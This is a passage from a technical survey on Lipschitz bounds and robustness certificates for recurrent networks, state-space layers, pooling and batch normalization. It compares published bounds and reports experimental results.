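where the sum runs from t = 1 to T. A change at step t therefore reaches the last state multiplied by at most ‖W‖^(T−t) ‖U‖. With ‖U‖ = 1, a change made 50 steps before the end arrives with a factor of at most 0.005 if ‖W‖ = 0.9, and 117 if ‖W‖ = 1.1.

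To turn this sum into a single number, we have to choose how to measure the input change and which outputs to count. Three choices are common and easy to confuse. In what follows, w denotes ‖W‖ and both runs start from the same state.

- The uniform-change bound assumes that every input moves by at most δ. The last state then moves by at most ‖U‖ (1 + w + … + w^(T−1)) δ. For w ≠ 1, this geometric series equals (w^T − 1)/(w − 1).
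- The last-state constant measures the input change by its Euclidean norm over the whole sequence. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most ‖U‖ √(1 + w² + … + w^(2T−2)).
- The sequence gain uses the Euclidean norm for the whole input sequence and for the whole sequence of states. It is at most ‖U‖ times the spectral norm of the T × T matrix with entries w^(i−j) on and below the diagonal and zeros above it. That norm never exceeds the geometric series in the uniform-change bound.

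For ‖U‖ = 1 and T = 100, the bounds are as follows.

| ‖W‖ | Uniform change, per unit δ | Last-state constant | Sequence gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.3 | 9.7 |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 64 |
| 1.1 | 138,000 | 30,100 | 72,200 |

A tanh network with one unit and no bias attains all of these values for small changes around the zero input. Its state stays at zero, where tanh has slope 1, so it responds like the linear recurrence h_t = w h_{t−1} + x_t.

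Using the wrong column can give a false certificate. At ‖W‖ = 0.9, using 2.3δ as the effect of moving every input by δ would underestimate it by a factor of more than four. The last-state constant can still give a valid bound when multiplied by the Euclidean length of the whole input change. Moving 100 inputs by δ each is a change of length 10δ, so the last state moves by at most 23δ. The uniform-change bound directly gives 10δ, which is less than half as large.

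When w < 1, the uniform-change bound and the sequence gain approach 1/(1 − w) as T grows, and the last-state constant approaches 1/√(1 − w²). When w = 1, the uniform-change bound grows like T, the sequence gain like 2T/π and the last-state constant like √T. When w > 1, all three grow exponentially with T.

Bounded activations limit how far large changes can move the state. Chen, Li and Zhao (2019), in *On Generalization Bounds of a Family of Recurrent Neural Networks*, use the same geometric series to bound how much the outputs depend on the weights, and so bound the error on new data. A state of n tanh units can't be longer than √n, and they use this cap instead of the series when it is smaller. For ‖W‖ above 1, their error bound grows polynomially with the sequence length, while an earlier one grew exponentially. But the cap doesn't lower the Lipschitz constant with respect to the inputs,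 because small changes determine that constant. In the one-unit network with w = 1.1, moving every input by 10⁻⁷ can still move the last state by about 0.014.

### When a spectral norm above 1 is harmless

The condition ‖W‖ < 1 is sufficient for a bound that holds at every length, but it isn't necessary. Manchester, Revay and Wang (2021), in *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning*, give the example

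W = [0.5 2; 0 0].

The recurrent weight matrix W = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0]] has a spectral norm of about 2.06, so multiplying the norms over 100 steps gives a bound of 2.6 × 10³¹ on how much a change in the hidden state can grow. But W² = W/2, so in a linear recurrence the change shrinks to at most about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ of its original size. W stretches vectors near the second axis, but it sends every vector onto the first axis, where each later multiplication halves it.

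A different norm on the state reveals this contraction. Measure the state by √(h₁² + 16h₂²). The vector Wh has first entry 0.5h₁ + 2h₂ and second entry 0. By Cauchy–Schwarz,

|0.5h₁ + 0.5 · (4h₂)| ≤ √0.5 · √(h₁² + 16h₂²),

so W has constant at most 0.71 in the new norm. The new norm is always between one and four times the Euclidean norm, so after k steps the Euclidean size of a change is at most 4 · 0.71^k times what it was.

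Manchester and colleagues' definition of contraction allows for this temporary growth. They call a model contracting if, for some K > 0 and some α below 1, any two runs with the same inputs but different initial states a and b stay within K αᵗ ‖a − b‖ of each other at every step t. In the example, K = 4 and α = 0.71.

For a linear recurrence, a suitable norm exists exactly when every eigenvalue of W has absolute value below 1. The norm has the form √(hᵀPh), where P is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues and WᵀPW − P has only negative ones. With an activation, the eigenvalues of W no longer determine whether such a norm exists. For example, the square of W = [2 −2; 2 −2] is zero, so without an activation any change to the state disappears after two steps. With a ReLU, if the inputs keep the first unit on and the second off, a change in the first unit doubles at every step. This happens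 because the ReLU removes the cancellation, as it did in the earlier network that computed |x|.

This problem can't arise when P is diagonal, because applying tanh or ReLU to each entry never increases a distance that only weights the entries differently. The norm √(h₁² + 16h₂²) has a diagonal P, so the matrix [0.5 2; 0 0] also gives a contracting tanh network. Bounded states don't guarantee contraction. Manchester and colleagues point out that a network with sigmoid activations keeps all its states in a bounded region but can still behave chaotically, with nearby trajectories separating rapidly.

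### Stable models forget

Miller and Hardt (2019), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, use a stricter definition. A recurrent model with update h_t = φ(h_{t−1}, x_t) is stable if there is a λ < 1 such that

‖φ(h, x) − φ(h′, x)‖ ≤ λ ‖h − h′‖ for all states h and h′ and every input x.

Each step must be a contraction in the state. The simple tanh network is stable in the Euclidean norm whenever ‖W‖ < 1. The network with W = [0.5 2; 0 0] fails this one-step test for some inputs, although it is contracting in the sense of Manchester and colleagues.

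Miller and Hardt prove that a stable model can ignore all but its most recent inputs. Suppose every input has length at most B, the update has constant L with respect to its input, and φ(0, 0) = 0. Summing the geometric series shows that no state is longer than LB/(1 − λ). Now start a second copy of the model from the zero state, k steps before the present, and feed it the same last k inputs. The two states begin at most LB/(1 − λ) apart, and each step multiplies their distance by at most λ. The final difference is therefore at most

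λᵏ LB/(1 − λ),

which is below a tolerance ε once k exceeds log(LB/((1 − λ)ε)) / log(1/λ). With LB = 1 and ε = 0.01, the model needs only its last 66 inputs if λ = 0.9, and its last 917 if λ = 0.99.

A feedforward network of depth k can therefore approximate the stable model. Miller and Hardt extend this to training: if the learning rate falls in proportion to 1/t, gradient descent gives the full and truncated models nearly the same weights. The same λ that makes the model robust by limiting the effect of a disturbance also limits how long the model can retain any information, including information it needs.

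### LSTMs and the size of the cell state

Long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs, were designed to remember for longer. They add a second state, the cell state c_t, and control it with gates, which are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1:

c_t = f_t ∘ c_{t−1} + i_t ∘ z_t and h_t = o_t ∘ tanh(c_t),

where ∘ multiplies entry by entry. The forget gate f_t, input gate i_t and output gate o_t are sigmoids of linear functions of h_{t−1} and x_t. The candidate z_t is a tanh of another such function. Each has its own recurrent matrix, W_f, W_i, W_o or W_z.

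If an entry of the forget gate changes by 0.01, the corresponding entry of f_t ∘ c_{t−1} changes by 0.01 times the cell state. If the cell state can be arbitrarily large, the update has no finite Lipschitz constant, a difficulty that returns with attention. Miller and Hardt therefore bound the cell state first. Let F be the largest value that any forget gate can take, which is below 1 when the weights and inputs are bounded. Entries of i_t and z_t never exceed 1 in size, so the largest entry of the cell state grows to at most 1 + F times its previous value. Starting from zero, it therefore never exceeds

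1/(1 − F).

That is 10 for F = 0.9 and 100 for F = 0.99. Measuring each matrix by its largest absolute row sum, Miller and Hardt then prove stability under four conditions:

- ‖W_i‖ and ‖W_o‖ are below 1 − F.
- ‖W_z‖ is at most (1 − F)/4.
- ‖W_f‖ is below (1 − F)².

The forget gate's condition has a square because the cell state, which can be as large as 1/(1 − F), multiplies any change in that gate. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so the combined influence of the previous h on the new state is at most

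(‖W_i‖ + ‖W_o‖ + ‖W_f‖/(1 − F))/4 + ‖W_z‖ < 1 − F.

The previous cell state contributes at most F, so the total is below 1 and each step contracts distances in the maximum norm. A single step might still expand Euclidean distances, but a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the state's dimension contracts them.

These conditions tightly restrict the recurrent weights. With F = 0.9, the absolute values of the entries in each row of W_f must add up to less than 0.01. To measure how this affects performance, Miller and Hardt trained ordinary single-layer networks, then retrained them while forcing the weights to satisfy the conditions after every update. Lower is better for music, perplexity and bits per character, while higher is better for slot-filling, which labels the words of a travel query.

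| Task (measure) | RNN | Stable RNN | LSTM | Stable LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music (negative log-likelihood) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Slot-filling (F1 score) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Words (perplexity) | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Characters (bits per character) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Under the constraints, the simple network performs almost as well as before, while the LSTM loses its whole advantage on characters and about a third of it on words. Miller and Hardt kept the settings they had tuned for the unconstrained models, so retuning might narrow the gap. Their LSTM conditions are also sufficient but not necessary, and weaker ones might reduce performance less.

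They also found signs that the influence of earlier states fades in practice in the unconstrained language models. Using real text as input, they searched by gradient ascent for pairs of states that stay far apart. The character-level LSTM became a contraction after about 80 steps and the word-level one after about 100. This is evidence about typical behaviour rather than a proof, and it does not cover unusual inputs.

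### Convex relaxation of the unrolled network

The geometric series uses only the norms of W and U, so it doesn't account for how the directions they stretch align. Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, keep the full matrices and simplify only the activation. Their method, RNN-SDP, bounds the Lipschitz constant of the last output. It treats the initial state as part of the input, so the bound also covers errors in that state.

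The method uses a single fact about tanh: between any two points, its average slope lies between 0 and 1. If a unit's input changes by a and its output by b, then b(a − b) ≥ 0. Write Δy for the change in the last output and Δv for the combined change in the inputs and the initial state. RNN-SDP looks for non-negative weights τ, one for each unit at each step, and the smallest K such that

‖Δy‖² − K² ‖Δv‖² + Σ 2τ b(a − b) ≤ 0

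for every combination of changes that satisfies the network's linear equations. The sum is never negative, so ‖Δy‖ can't exceed K‖Δv‖, which makes K a Lipschitz bound. Finding the best weights is a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimization problem that standard software can solve.

Hamelbeck and Schiffer tested the method on 100 small networks trained to predict the water levels in a simulated system of three connected tanks. They penalized recurrent norms above 1 and continued training until ‖W‖ was below 1. They also searched for the largest sensitivity by gradient ascent from five starting points. The certified bound exceeded the search result by less than 1% at length 1 and by about 30% for long sequences. The true constant lies between the two, so the relaxation overestimates it by at most about 30%, far less than the product bounds did in the earlier feedforward examples.

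Random sampling did much worse than gradient ascent, even with ten million pairs of inputs, and the gap grew with sequence length. Limiting the inputs to [−1, 1] tightened the certificates by only 1.1% on average, probably because tanh is steepest near zero and the most sensitive inputs were already in that range.

The bound was highest for short sequences and levelled off after roughly ten steps, as the influence of the initial state faded. Controllers that restart their model often may never reach this less sensitive regime.

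Hamelbeck and Schiffer chose the last output, arguing that measuring the whole output sequence can underestimate sensitivity. In their example, the inputs change by 4 and 3 and the outputs by 5 and 0, so the ratio is 1 for the whole sequence and 5/4 for the first step alone. But a Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio over all pairs of sequences, and leaving the second input unchanged gives a whole-sequence ratio of at least 5/4 too. In general, the constant for the whole sequence is never smaller than the constant for any one of its outputs.

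### Incremental gain

RNN-SDP certifies one length at a time, and its optimization problem grows with that length. Control theory offers a way to cover every length at once. Manchester and colleagues say that a model has an incremental gain of at most γ if, for every T and every pair of input sequences from the same initial state,

Σ ‖y_t − y′_t‖² ≤ γ² Σ ‖x_t − x′_t‖²,

where both sums run up to step T. This is a Lipschitz bound for the map from input sequence to output sequence, and it corresponds to the sequence gain in the earlier table.

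The proof needs a storage function V, which assigns a non-negative number to the difference between two states and is zero when they are equal. Suppose that at every step

V(new difference) − V(old difference) ≤ γ² ‖x_t − x′_t‖² − ‖y_t − y′_t‖².

Adding these inequalities cancels the intermediate values of V. The first value is zero because the runs start from the same state, and the last is non-negative, which leaves the required bound.

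For the recurrence h_t = 0.9h_{t−1} + x_t with output h_t, the function V(d) = 9d² proves a gain of 10. Let d be the old difference in state and e the difference in input, so the new difference is 0.9d + e. The required inequality is 10(0.9d + e)² ≤ 9d² + 100e², and the right side minus the left equals 0.9(d − 10e)², which is never negative. The same proof works with a tanh around the update, because tanh never enlarges the new difference.

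In higher dimensions, V(d) = dᵀPd for a suitable matrix P, and the same slope inequality that RNN-SDP uses constrains the activation. Checking a trained network's stability with this V is a convex problem. Training a stable network is harder because the set of stable matrices isn't convex. For example, [0.5 2; 0 0] and [0 0; 2 0.5] both have largest eigenvalue 0.5, but their average has an eigenvalue of 1.25.

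Manchester and colleagues avoid the problem by writing the update implicitly, as E h_t = F h_{t−1} + …, with an extra invertible matrix E. Many choices of E and F describe the same network, and this freedom makes the joint condition on the weights and P convex. The resulting family includes every stable linear model, whereas a limit on ‖W‖ would exclude some. A later version, the recurrent equilibrium network, satisfies the condition for all values of its trainable parameters, so ordinary gradient descent can train it. On vibration data from an F-16 aircraft, it combined accuracy and low sensitivity better than an LSTM or a standard recurrent network.

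### State-space layers

State-space layers drop the activation between time steps and apply nonlinear functions only to the layer's output. This makes them fast on long sequences and simplifies their analysis. How much simpler the analysis becomes depends on whether the recurrence coefficients are fixed or computed from the input.

#### Fixed recurrences

A fixed layer computes h_{t+1} = A h_t + B x_t and outputs z_t = C h_t + D x_t. The difference between two runs follows the same linear equations, so the Lipschitz constant equals the largest amplification of any single input sequence, starting from a zero state. When A's eigenvalues have absolute values below 1, this constant has an exact formula. It is the largest spectral norm of

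D + C(e^{iω}I − A)⁻¹B

over all frequencies ω, known as the H∞ norm. For A = 0.9, B = C = 1 and D = 0, the maximum occurs at ω = 0 and equals 10. The bounded real lemma gives an equivalent test: the constant is below γ exactly when a certain matrix inequality has a solution P.

Massai, Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate (2025), in *L2RU*, build deep networks from such layers. A linear recurrence with gain at most γᵢ feeds a nonlinear function with constant at most ζᵢ, and a skip connection adds the layer's input. Each layer is thus a residual block with branch constant at most γᵢζᵢ. With a linear encoder E before the stack and a linear decoder H after it, the whole network has the bound

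‖E‖ · ‖H‖ · (1 + γ₁ζ₁) · … · (1 + γᵣζᵣ)

for r layers. L2RU scales the decoder so that this product equals a value chosen in advance, whatever the other parameters are.

Massai and colleagues state their guarantee as an ℒ₂ bound, ‖f(x)‖ ≤ γ‖x‖, which limits the size of the output but does not, in general, limit the difference between two outputs. For instance, the function x·sin(x) satisfies it with γ = 1, although its slope grows without limit. For L2RU, the same product is also a Lipschitz bound, because every part is linear or has a known Lipschitz constant. *Free Parametrization of L_2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control* (2026) also bounds the size of the output, with an additional term for the initial state. Such a bound helps to prove that a feedback loop is stable, but a certified radius needs a bound on the difference between outputs.

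L2RU comes in two versions. One uses a dense matrix A and can represent almost every linear system within the chosen bound when the input, state and output have equal dimensions. The other uses a diagonal A, which allows faster parallel computation but excludes some systems that meet the bound. Massai and colleagues trained only the linear part of each version to imitate an eight-dimensional system with a gain of exactly 3. The dense version had lower error at every bound they tried, from 1 to 12, and recovered the true gain once the bound was somewhat above 3. The diagonal version's gain stayed well below 3 even when the bound was much looser.

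#### Input-dependent recurrences

Mamba, a widely used state-space architecture, computes its recurrence coefficients from the input. A timescale controls how quickly the state decays. The decay factor multiplies the state and can change with the input, which creates the same difficulty as an LSTM's forget gate.

Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024), in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, prove that the recurrence's largest Lyapunov exponent is at most zero, so a disturbance to the state can't grow exponentially in the long run. Their proof holds the input-dependent coefficients at their original values, so it doesn't cover input changes that alter them.

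Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, do cover them. They study one entry of the state, which follows

h_t = a_t h_{t−1} + (1 − a_t) c_t, with a_t = exp(−λΔ_t).

Here Δ_t > 0 is the timescale, λ > 0 is a fixed decay rate, and c_t is a target value computed from the input. Each new state is a weighted average of the old state and the target. If the initial state and every target lie between −M and M, the state stays in that range.

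If the decay factors are held fixed, moving every target by at most η moves the state by at most η, however long the sequence is. A decay factor close to 1 makes the geometric series decay slowly, but the small weight 1 − a_t on each new target exactly compensates. This compensation is harder to preserve when the decay factors change too.

Humphries and Midgley do so by measuring the timescale's change as a ratio. If the timescales in two runs differ by at most a factor of e^ρ at each step, the decay factors differ by at most (e^ρ − 1)(1 − a_t). The error that a step adds is therefore proportional to the weight that the step gives to its target. The old state and the target are at most 2M apart, so the distance d_t between the two runs satisfies

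d_t ≤ a_t d_{t−1} + (1 − a_t) E, where E = η + 2M(e^ρ − 1).

This is again a weighted average, so two runs from the same start never get farther apart than E. With M = 1, η = 0 and ρ = 0.1, the bound is 0.21. Humphries and Midgley also construct runs whose distance approaches η + 2M tanh(ρ/2), which is 0.10 here. So for small changes, no bound that depends only on M, η and ρ can improve on theirs by more than a factor of about 2.

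An earlier bound by Cao and colleagues measures the timescale's change as a difference instead. When the timescale is tiny, a fixed difference can have a very large relative effect. If λΔ_t = 0.0001, adding 0.01 to it changes the decay factor by almost 100 times the weight on the new target. Their bound therefore grows linearly with the sequence length unless the timescale has a positive lower limit.

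The new theorem covers real decay factors between 0 and 1 and an exact form of the update. A similar bound holds for the slightly different update in Mamba's released code if the timescale has an upper limit. The theorem doesn't cover Mamba-3, whose decay factors are complex numbers.

Humphries and Midgley extended the bound to whole Mamba blocks and tested it on two small models trained on one day of stock-market orders. As in the uniform-change bound, they let every entry of the block's normalized input change by at most δ at every position. The bounds for the two blocks of the model with timescales limited to between 0.001 and 0.1 were 9.3 and 6.1 million. Substituting an additive bound like Cao and colleagues' gave a tighter bound for the first eight steps but made the block bounds about 540 times larger at length 5,000. With Mamba's usual timescale function, the additive version was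 about 20,000 times larger at that length.

Even the new bounds were 300,000 to 3 million times larger than the sensitivities found with gradient attacks. The recurrence accounts for only part of the gap. Humphries and Midgley compared the bound after each stage with the effect of random changes. They found that the scan over time widened the gap by a factor of 18 to 39, and the final gate and output projection by a factor of 98 to 147.

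Most of the looseness came from allowing every possible input to the block and assuming the worst case at each stage separately. A local bound for changes of at most 10⁻⁴ around a particular input, where the timescales are known, was at most 12.7 times the attack's value.

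## Pooling and batch normalization

Convolutional image classifiers combine convolutions with two simpler kinds of layer, pooling and batch normalization. Pooling shrinks an image by replacing each small window of values with a single number, such as the average or the maximum. Batch normalization shifts and rescales each channel, which is one of the stacked images that a convolution produces. In a trained network, both layers have Lipschitz constants that can be worked out by hand, but published rules give conflicting factors for pooling, and many bounds omit the factor for batch normalization.

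### Pooling without overlap

Suppose a window has k entries and an input change alters them by d₁, …, d_k. Their sum changes by d₁ + … + d_k, which is at most √k · ‖d‖ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with equality when all the changes are equal. Sum pooling therefore has constant √k. Average pooling divides the sum by k, so its constant is 1/√k. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (Tavasoli Naeini, Bereyhi et al., 2025) gives both values for networks that judge whether an image is real or generated.

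The maximum of a window can't change by more than the largest change in any of its entries, so max pooling has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. This bound is tight because raising the largest entry raises the maximum by the same amount.

If the windows don't overlap, they cover separate parts of the input, so the whole layer has the same constant as one window. The same is true of channels that are pooled separately. Many image classifiers end by averaging each channel over a 7×7 grid of positions, and this step has constant 1/√49 = 1/7. Summing over the grid instead would have constant 7.

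Dividing by 49 lowers the constant but, like any rescaling, doesn't by itself enlarge the certified radius, because a final linear layer with weights 49 times as large cancels the division.

Averaging can help when it replaces a layer that discards values. A 1×1 convolution with stride 2 uses only one position in four, and this selection has Lipschitz constant 1, whereas averaging 2×2 blocks has constant 1/2. Tsuzuku and colleagues made this replacement in a 16-layer residual network that recognizes house numbers, and raised training's target radius from 0.01 to 0.1. The median certified radius rose from about 0.03 to over 0.08, while accuracy fell from 96% to 86%. They made both changes at once, so it's unclear how much the pooling contributed.

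### Overlapping windows

When windows overlap, one entry can affect several outputs. Suppose each entry lies in at most r windows, and the function applied to each window has a constant of at most L. Write d for the change in the whole input and d_w for its part inside window w. The squared change in the output is at most

Σ_w L² ‖d_w‖² ≤ r L² ‖d‖²,

because the sum counts each entry's squared change at most r times. The layer's constant is therefore at most √r · L.

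For max pooling, this bound is exact whenever some entry lies in r windows. If that entry is larger than all the others, raising it slightly raises all r outputs by the same amount.

A common case, found near the input of standard ResNets, is max pooling over 3×3 windows with stride 2. Along one axis the windows cover entries 1–3, 3–5, 5–7 and so on, so entry 3 lies in two of them. In two dimensions up to four windows share an entry, and the constant is √4 = 2. For k×k windows with stride s on an n×n input, counted after padding, Tsuzuku and colleagues give

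r = ⌈min(k, n − k + 1)/s⌉²,

where ⌈ ⌉ rounds up. The term n − k + 1 is the number of places where a window could fit along one axis, which matters for small inputs. An 8×8 window fits only once on an 8×8 input, so r = 1.

For average pooling, the √r rule can overestimate the Lipschitz constant. With 3×3 windows and stride 2 it gives 2 · 1/3 ≈ 0.67, but the true constant on a large image is about 0.56. The bound is loose because it uses r = 4 for every entry, while three quarters of the entries lie in only one or two windows. The exact value can be derived one axis at a time. Along one axis, neighbouring windows share one entry, so the layer's matrix times its transpose has 3/9 on the diagonal and 1/9 next to it. Its largest eigenvalue approaches 5/9 as the image grows, so the one-dimensional constant approaches √(5/9) and the two-dimensional constant approaches its square, 5/9.

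Published rules for the 3×3, stride-2 max pooling layer range from 1 to 4:

- Gouk and colleagues state that common pooling layers have a constant of at most 1 in every p-norm. This is true in the maximum norm, and in any p-norm if the windows are disjoint. With overlap, the constant of max pooling in the p-norm is r^(1/p), so the Euclidean value is 2. The small network in their experiments uses 2×2 windows, which don't overlap at the usual stride of 2.
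- Tsuzuku and colleagues' theorem gives √r = 2, which is correct. They improve on an earlier count by Moustapha Cissé and colleagues, who set r to the window's full size, 9, and would get 3.
- Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, cite Tsuzuku's result but leave out the square root, which gives r = 4. That is a valid bound, but twice as large as necessary. Their comparisons between whole networks report ratios of bounds, and in a product bound the extra factor cancels.

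Using a Lipschitz constant of 1 for an overlapping max pooling layer can invalidate a certificate, though another error may compensate for it. In a ResNet with this layer near the input and 7×7 average pooling at the end, the pooling factors are 2 and 1/7, so their product is 2/7. Setting both factors to 1 still gives a valid bound, but it is 3.5 times too large. Using 1 for max pooling and the correct 1/7 for average pooling gives half the correct product.

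The overlap rule also covers convolutions, which apply one matrix to every window. Tsuzuku and colleagues show that a convolution's spectral norm lies between that matrix's norm and √r times that norm. For a 3×3 convolution with stride 1 on a large image, √r is 3. Some training methods penalize only the matrix's norm, so they can underestimate the Lipschitz constant of such a convolution by up to a factor of 3.

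### Batch normalization at inference

For each channel i, batch normalization computes

yᵢ = γᵢ (xᵢ − μᵢ)/√(σᵢ² + epsilon) + βᵢ.

Here μᵢ and σᵢ² are a mean and a variance, γᵢ and βᵢ are learned numbers, and epsilon is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. During training, the layer computes the mean and variance from the current batch and keeps running averages of both. At inference it uses the running averages because, as *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) notes, a deployed network may not receive its inputs in batches.

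With the averages stored, nothing in the formula except xᵢ depends on the input. The layer is a fixed diagonal matrix plus a shift, and its constant is exactly

maxᵢ |γᵢ|/√(σᵢ² + epsilon).

This holds in every p-norm, because a diagonal matrix stretches most along one coordinate axis. Gouk and colleagues omit epsilon from the formula, which makes their bound slightly too large but still valid. LayerNorm has no such fixed matrix, because it computes its scale from the current input.

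A channel that hardly varied on the training data can dominate this maximum. With γ = 1 and epsilon = 10⁻⁵, a common setting, a channel with variance 1 has a factor of 1, one with variance 10⁻⁴ has a factor of 95, and one that never varied has a factor of 316. The bound must hold for inputs that activate a low-variance channel, even if no natural image does.

### Folding the scales into the weights

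Batch normalization usually comes directly after a linear layer or convolution W. If S is the diagonal matrix of scales, the two layers together apply the single matrix SW. Bounding them jointly gives ‖SW‖, which is never larger than the separate bound ‖S‖ · ‖W‖ and is often much smaller. Take

W = diag(1, 10) and S = diag(10, 0.1).

Multiplying the separate norms of S and W gives a bound of 10 · 10 = 100, but SW = diag(10, 1), so the true constant is 10. The bound is loose because S and W stretch most along different axes, as in the earlier two-matrix example.

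Batch normalization tends to produce this mismatch because it divides each channel by the standard deviation of W's output. A row of W with large weights usually has an output with high variance, so it gets a small scale. In the example, if the two inputs each have variance 1, W's outputs have standard deviations of 1 and 10. The scales in S then correspond to γ = 10 and γ = 1.

Tsuzuku and colleagues compute the joint norm by running power iteration on the convolution and the normalization as one operation. They found that power iteration on a normalization layer alone can get stuck during training. The vector converges to one with a single non-zero entry, at the channel with the largest scale, and stays there even after another channel's scale becomes larger. Adding a little noise to the vector at every step prevents this. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved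 Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues, 2023) also folds the scales into an adjacent linear layer, as engineers commonly do when deploying a trained network.

In many residual networks the order is normalization, ReLU, convolution, so the first normalization in a branch has no linear layer directly before it. The next convolution W can absorb its scales instead. Since ReLU(st) = s · ReLU(t) for any positive s, a channel can be scaled after the ReLU rather than before it, once the shift is adjusted to match. The bound for the pair is then ‖W|S|‖ instead of ‖W‖ · ‖S‖, where |S| contains the absolute values of the scales. A negative γ leaves a sign change before the ReLU, and this sign change has Lipschitz constant 1.

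### The layer in training

During training, batch normalization computes the mean and variance from the current batch, so each example's output depends on all the other examples in the batch. How sensitive an output is to its own input therefore also depends on those examples.

Consider one channel with γ = 1 and a batch of three examples, and vary the value t of the third. If the other two have values −1 and 1, the third output is

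(2t/3)/√(2/3 + 2t²/9 + epsilon).

In a batch of three scalars t, −1 and 1, batch normalization without a learned scale and shift maps t to (2t/3)/√(2t²/9 + 2/3 + ε). This function is steepest at t = 0, where its slope is about 0.82. If the other two values are both 0, the term 2/3 under the root disappears and the slope at t = 0 is (2/3)/√ε, or about 211 for ε = 10⁻⁵. The Lipschitz constant for one example therefore depends on the other values in its batch. Changing t also changes the outputs of the other two examples.

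Training-time batch normalization has a finite Lipschitz constant if the whole batch is treated as a single input. The constant is the largest |γ|/√ε over the channels, and it is reached when all the examples are identical. But it bounds how the outputs for a whole training batch change together, so it isn't the constant needed to certify a classifier's answer for one image.

This dependence causes practical trouble for methods that measure sensitivity during training. Gouk, Pfahringer and colleagues (2018), in *MaxGain*, limit how much each layer magnifies the examples it actually receives. Their measurements became unstable when the network used batch normalization, which they attribute to small batches and hidden activations that are mostly zero. Training became more reliable when they recomputed the normalized values with the running averages before adjusting the weights. Tsuzuku and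 colleagues likewise use the inference formula throughout training. The formula is exact for the finished network but doesn't bound the layer during training, so they justify using it there by experiment. A certificate computed this way covers a network only when it runs with its stored averages.

### How normalization undoes a constraint on the weights

If a training method halves the weights of a convolution to reduce its spectral norm, the standard deviation of the convolution's output also halves, so the batch normalization after it divides by half as much. Apart from the effect of epsilon, the normalized output doesn't change. Limiting ‖W‖ therefore places almost no limit on the combined matrix SW unless the method also limits γ. Gouk and colleagues cite a related result by Twan van Laarhoven that, with batch normalization, penalizing large weights doesn't regularize the network and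 only changes the effective learning rate.

Tsuzuku and colleagues tested several methods on the house-number task, using the 16-layer residual network with batch normalization. Two of the methods, Parseval networks and spectral norm regularization, control the weight matrices but do not account for the normalization layers. The table gives accuracy against a gradient-based attack at each allowed size of change.

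| Training method | No attack | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 98.3% | 72.4% | 21.0% | 2.0% |
| Parseval network | 98.3% | 71.4% | 17.9% | 0.9% |
| Spectral norm regularization | 98.3% | 73.7% | 20.4% | 1.4% |
| Lipschitz-margin training | 96.4% | 86.9% | 55.1% | 17.7% |

The two methods that ignore normalization do about as well as ordinary weight decay, as one would expect if the normalization layers cancel the methods' effect. Lipschitz-margin training, Tsuzuku and colleagues' own method, both includes the normalization scales in its bound and enlarges the margins, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from each.

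Gouk and colleagues constrain normalization layers directly. After every training step they compute max |γᵢ|/σᵢ from the moving average of the variance, because the variance of a single batch is too noisy. If the result exceeds a chosen limit λ, they scale all the γᵢ down until it equals λ. They apply the same limit to each weight matrix separately, so they don't get the benefit of folding. The stored variance lags behind the weights, so a final certificate should use the values at the end of training.

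They aimed to improve accuracy on new images rather than to certify the network, and combining the constraint with batch normalization worked well for this. They compared the constraint with and without batch normalization in VGG-19, a convolutional network without skip connections.

| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 88.4% | 56.1% |
| Constraint only | 89.0% | 57.5% |
| Batch normalization only | 90.5% | 64.2% |
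| Both | 93.3% | 70.2% |

The constraint adds 2.8 and 6.0 points with batch normalization, compared with 0.6 and 1.4 without it, so it has some effect in the normalized network. The paper doesn't report a version that constrains the weights but leaves γ free, which would show whether the gains come from limiting γ.

It is hard to say how often published bounds leave out batch normalization. Tsuzuku and colleagues wrote in 2018 that earlier work had ignored it, and Delattre and colleagues wrote in 2023 that bounds for whole networks rarely include it, but neither paper gives a count. Some researchers avoid the problem by removing the layer, as Tavasoli Naeini and colleagues do by default. If a network contains the layer, a product that omits the layer's factor isn't a valid bound, and it may be too low or too high depending on the layer's scales.

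The omission also matters for claims that a Lipschitz constraint does not reduce accuracy. Delattre and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a penalty that brought the spectral norm of every convolution to about 1. Accuracy was 93.5%, against 93.3% without the penalty. But a standard ResNet-18 has batch normalization after each convolution, and the penalty applies only to the convolutions. The normalization layers can restore the scale that the penalty removes, which probably explains why accuracy did not fall. In the convex potential networks, the constraint covers every layer, and it reduced accuracy by several points.

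### Smoothness of the loss

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, report that batch normalization improves the Lipschitz constant of the loss. They keep the training data fixed, vary the weights, and examine how quickly the loss and its gradient change. A small constant of this kind makes training easier because the gradient remains a good guide over a longer step. It does not limit how much the trained network's output can change when an image changes, which is what the network's input-output constant does.

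The loss can have a small Lipschitz constant in the weights even when the model has a large one in its input. For example, let f(x) apply batch normalization to wx, with a single weight w > 0 and negligible epsilon. Both wx and its standard deviation are proportional to w, so w cancels and the loss has Lipschitz constant 0 in w. The slope of f in x is γ/σ, where σ is now the standard deviation of the training inputs. With γ = 1 and σ = 0.01, that slope is 100.

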